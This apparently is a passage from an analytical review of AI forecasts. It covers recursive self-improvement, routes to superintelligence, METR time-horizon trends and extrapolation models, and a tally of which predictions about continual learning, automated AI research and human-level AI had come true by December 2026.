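Developers can protect the self-improvement loop by testing every change on unseen tasks, repeating the tests and keeping old versions to return to. AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both do some of this. But careful testing slows the loop because it takes compute and time. It is also easiest where feedback is already fast and clear.

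The shrinking gains in *MetaRSI / RSI2* suggest that the remaining problems may also get harder. The main counterargument comes from METR, which found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding largely on trust. A laboratory working at twice its old speed might also not yet have reached the constraints that would limit it at ten times the old speed.

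Experts who have looked at the same developments still disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. It describes one view in which automation rapidly increases capabilities, and another in which AI is a mundane extension of the software researchers already use. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far it would speed up AI capabilities. It seems right to separate these two questions, because a laboratory could automate nearly all its research tasks and still have to wait for more chips.

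### Four routes to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is also only one way in which AI might pass far beyond human ability. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, names four routes from AGI, or human-level general AI, to superintelligence:

- larger models trained on more data
- new technical paradigms
- better coordination among many agents
- recursive self-improvement

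Pooling lessons across copies of an agent belongs mostly to the third. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn mainly from experience, which would be a new paradigm if it replaced training on human text.

The routes can help one another. An AI system doing research might discover a better learning algorithm, which would count as both self-improvement and a new paradigm, and a large group of agents might find it sooner than one agent could. One route can also fail without stopping the others. If self-improvement stalled because each round gained less than the last, developers could still build larger models for as long as they could pay for them.

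These routes also share some obstacles. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of a longer DeepMind report on them, lists a shortage of data, the slowness of real-world experiments, and the difficulty of forming new concepts from raw data. Better algorithms might reduce the need for data, but they would not speed up the physical processes that some experiments depend on, such as crop growth.

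In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They treat the size of the obstacles to continued acceleration in AI progress as an open research question, and conclude that such acceleration over the next few years cannot be ruled out. If it happens, they expect a series of large changes as AI advances in one field after another, rather than a single leap when it reaches human level.

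## Forecasts of when agents will learn on the job and pass human level

Forecasts published in November 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to 2040. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they are also predicting the dates of different events. For example, an AI could automate AI research without learning on the job, or learn any job without outperforming the best people at it.

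### What the forecasters are dating

Patel gave the clearest definition of learning on the job in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The AI must learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For instance, after six months an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

Human-level AI has no agreed definition. In December 2025 Patel meant AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents that could work like an employee were about a decade away. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to check and judges it unlikely to come true.

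Automated AI research has several stages. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says an automated coder has arrived when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the date of a later stage, the superhuman AI researcher. At that stage, a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

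Forecasters also use "superintelligence" to mean different things. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) applies it to AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls almost the same level AGI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has in mind a system powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

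*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the more cautious Ege Erdil. In September, Patel had interviewed three researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose forecast appears in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the oldest forecasts here. It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) all expected AGI within five years.

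| Forecaster | Made | Event | Probability or range | Role of continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning on the job** | | | | |
| Patel | June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 | The event itself |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by end of 2028 | The event itself, sped up by automated research |
| Sutskever | Nov 2025 | Learning as well as a person, then becoming superhuman | 5 to 20 years | The event itself |
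| Patel | Dec 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years | The event itself |
| **Human-level AI** | | | | |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within 5 years | Not specified |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians later | Arrives in early 2027 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | Possibly unnecessary, in Amodei's view |
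| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | Agents that work like employees | About a decade | One of several missing abilities |
| Patel | Dec 2025 | Automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | A decade or two | The main missing ability |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not specified |
| **Automated AI research** | | | | |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Not a condition |
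| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Not a condition |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Not a condition |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Months to a couple of years | Lacking, but no longer a barrier |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | AI-accelerated progress past its safety threshold | Expected, no date | Not specified |
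| **Superhuman ability** | | | | |
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | Superhuman agents | No date | Central |
| Schulman | Sept 2026 | Better than top experts at all intellectual work on a computer | 3 to 4 years | Not specified |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not a condition |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Follows automated research |
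| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Not specified |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not specified |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 | Follows automated research |

*AI 2027* is easy to misread because it bases its story on the most likely year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 10%, and later dates the rest, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

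### Can AI automate research before it learns like a person?

Patel and Kokotajlo originally disagreed mostly about the order of events. In a comment on the June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo reasoned that once AI could write code better than people, research would speed up, and a method for learning on the job that seemed due in 2032 might arrive within the same year. Greenblatt, whose median forecast for rapid, dramatic change was roughly 2032, also expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could learn from as few examples as the best people.

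In December 2025 Patel called this order of events "super implausible". He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also thought AI companies were contradicting themselves by paying experts to create training exercises for spreadsheets and web browsers, which would be unnecessary if they were about to build a system that could learn any job.

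By November 2026, Patel had largely accepted Kokotajlo's order. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months, mainly because of AI's results in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up research. The mathematics results showed that a system could solve problems that had defeated experts without first learning as people do. Patel thinks much of AI research suits such a system even better, because an AI company can use any change that makes training cheaper even if nobody understands it, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true.

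In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he now expects automated research to get around the weakness. If AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, it will presumably also have learned to do their jobs by then. In 2025, he gave even odds of that happening by 2032.

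The argument against this order is that continual learning may need a new idea, and AI has been much better at solving problems than at choosing them. Charlie O'Neill, who took part in the September discussion with Schulman, gave the example of OpenAI's early decision to train a network to predict the next word while DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. Nobody could have found that direction by optimising a score. O'Neill worries that AI progress might stall because it needs a new kind of system that existing AI can't invent.

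Continual learning falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers can already measure how much an agent improves with experience, so automated researchers have a score to optimise. But methods that score well on a short benchmark may stop working after six months on the job, and finding that out takes longer than checking a proof.

### Judgement, extrapolation and simulation

Patel's original dates were personal judgements, stated as bets he would take at even odds. His argument for 2032 was that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also thought the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall after 2030, because the computing power used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and chips, electricity and money would soon limit that growth. A forecaster using judgement can weigh considerations like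 these that no data set covers, but other people can't check how much weight each one got.

Extrapolation makes the assumptions visible. The AI Futures Project's favourite method in August 2026 starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time until an automated coder arrives is

months = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

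where *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which means May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the answer would be November 2027.

The estimate of *u* is the weak point. Kokotajlo chose 2, but Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low.

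The group also extrapolated from task length and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but the same people had guessed the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The group's full model also includes the feedback loop between better AI and faster research, which a straight extrapolation leaves out. Each author chooses ranges for the uncertain quantities, and the model simulates many possible futures.

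Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of this model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

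They were right to take the surprise seriously, but the February date comes from an unlikely case in a model that had just failed, for reasons they do not yet know. The date also depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half of it, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests it might have, the speed-up from AI would be nearer 1.45.

### METR's time horizons

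METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It has models attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Doubling times have been getting shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

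A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. The horizon would reach that length in October 2028 at the current rate, in March 2029 at the 2025 rate, and in June 2030 at the historical rate.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds only about half the time on tasks of that length. If β is 1, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Such high reliability is also hard to measure, because METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

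Time horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies as on METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much bigger gap for real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may partly reflect errors in the extrapolation.

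Models also did worse when METR tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

### Why longer tasks do not date lasting learning

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can complete each one without remembering the others. A bookkeeping agent with a 2,000-hour horizon might finish a year's accounts in a single run. If the harness then discarded the context, the agent would enter $125,000 for the $1,250 invoice again the following January. An agent with a one-hour horizon could avoid the mistake if it had a note about cents.

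Agents may need to learn during a very long task, so longer time horizons probably reflect better learning within a session. To measure learning that lasts beyond a session, METR would have to test how much agents improve over a series of related tasks. A trend in that improvement might help forecast when agents will learn on the job.

Even then, forecasters would have to decide what level counts as success. The AI Futures Project moved away from time horizons because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It is even harder to name the task length that an agent could reach only by learning to remember.

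Agents might also gain lasting learning through a discovery that can't be forecast from trends. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compared the problem to reasoning, which looked like a basic limitation of language models until researchers found they could train them to think in steps. If a similar trick exists for continual learning, agents with short horizons could benefit from it too.

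In Kokotajlo's forecast, agents' ability to complete longer tasks leads to automated coding, which speeds up research, which produces a way to learn on the job. This is a reasonable argument, but a 3.6-month doubling time in task length is evidence only about the first step.

### Which predictions have come true

Several predictions have come due, or are close enough to compare with events:

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
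|---|---|
| AI researchers, Dec 2024: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 (median) | Solved in September 2026 |
| Todd, Aug 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned at a rate of about $65 billion |
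| *AI 2027*: China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Cotra, Jan 2026: 24-hour time horizon by end of 2026 (median) | Up to 27 hours, on newer tasks |
| Patel, Dec 2025: companies release an early form of continual learning in 2026 | Partly true |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | True as of October |

Most of these comparisons come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts underestimated progress, partly because he thought the faster pace after 2024 might return to its old rate.

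Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics and other work with checkable answers. They were much more accurate about the wider economy, where they correctly expected little change. This fits Patel's observation in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Their underestimates of progress in mathematics are therefore only weak evidence that forecasters have also underestimated learning on the job, where rewards are slower and harder to check.

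In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided by March that the January forecast of 24 hours was much too conservative, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. But that result's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure was close to Cotra's original median. The tasks changed, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but one noisy result seems to have moved the forecast too far.

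Patel's prediction about continual learning has only partly come true. The main assistants mostly store lessons as text, and Cursor updates its models' weights for only one type of work. Patel also expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, and revenue is well on its way to that level.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%. Such an average combines measures as different as benchmark scores, data centres and revenue.

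The most important measure for a feedback loop is how much AI speeds up research, and estimates of it have varied widely. In early 2026, Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the scenario team's own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have sped up abruptly during the year, but at least one of the estimates could also be badly wrong.

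Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In June 2025 his median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than his median while writing *AI 2027*. By the start of 2026 he did not expect even an automated coder until late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. The November revision returned his forecast to roughly where it began. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence changes quickly, but changes this large suggest that a forecast for a particular year deserves little confidence.

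According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario has continual learning arriving soon, in early 2027. It begins as frequent retraining, which Cursor already does for programming, and more elegant methods follow in the middle of the year. The three researchers in the September discussion set a higher standard. They expect the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, and finally an hour, and would consider continual learning solved only when it reaches an hour.

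### What would settle each forecast

Patel's 2032 forecast is fairly easy to test. A company could hire a human editor and an AI editor on the same day, give them the same work and feedback for six months, and have people judge the results without knowing who did which work. Because the forecast covers any white-collar work, the test would have to include many jobs. The same experiment would settle Kokotajlo's forecast for the end of 2028.

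Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had expected this by the end of 2026. An accountant could check the return, but one correct return would not show that the agent was reliable. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both taxes and on-the-job learning.

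A superhuman AI researcher would be harder for outsiders to recognise, since no company is likely to dismiss its whole research staff to find out. A company could instead give the same computing power to an all-AI team and to its best researchers working without AI, then compare their discoveries. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government pause could delay the predicted event without proving the forecast wrong.

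A single outcome can't show which of two probability forecasts was better. If no AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, that will favour Erdil's 20% forecast over a 50% forecast by only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. If one does, that will favour the 50% forecast by 2.5 to 1.

Some forecasts are hard or impossible to check because they are too vague. Silver and Sutton's essay gives no date for superhuman agents, although Sutton has since said he hopes to combine the parts of a continually learning system within a couple of years. Karpathy's "about a decade" has no probability attached. Sutskever's range is 2030 to 2045, so it will be hard to prove wrong for many years. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment it based on what it expected from future models. The filing is a serious warning about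 recursive self-improvement, but it gives no date or measured level, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has come true.

Erdil has made some predictions that people can check much sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
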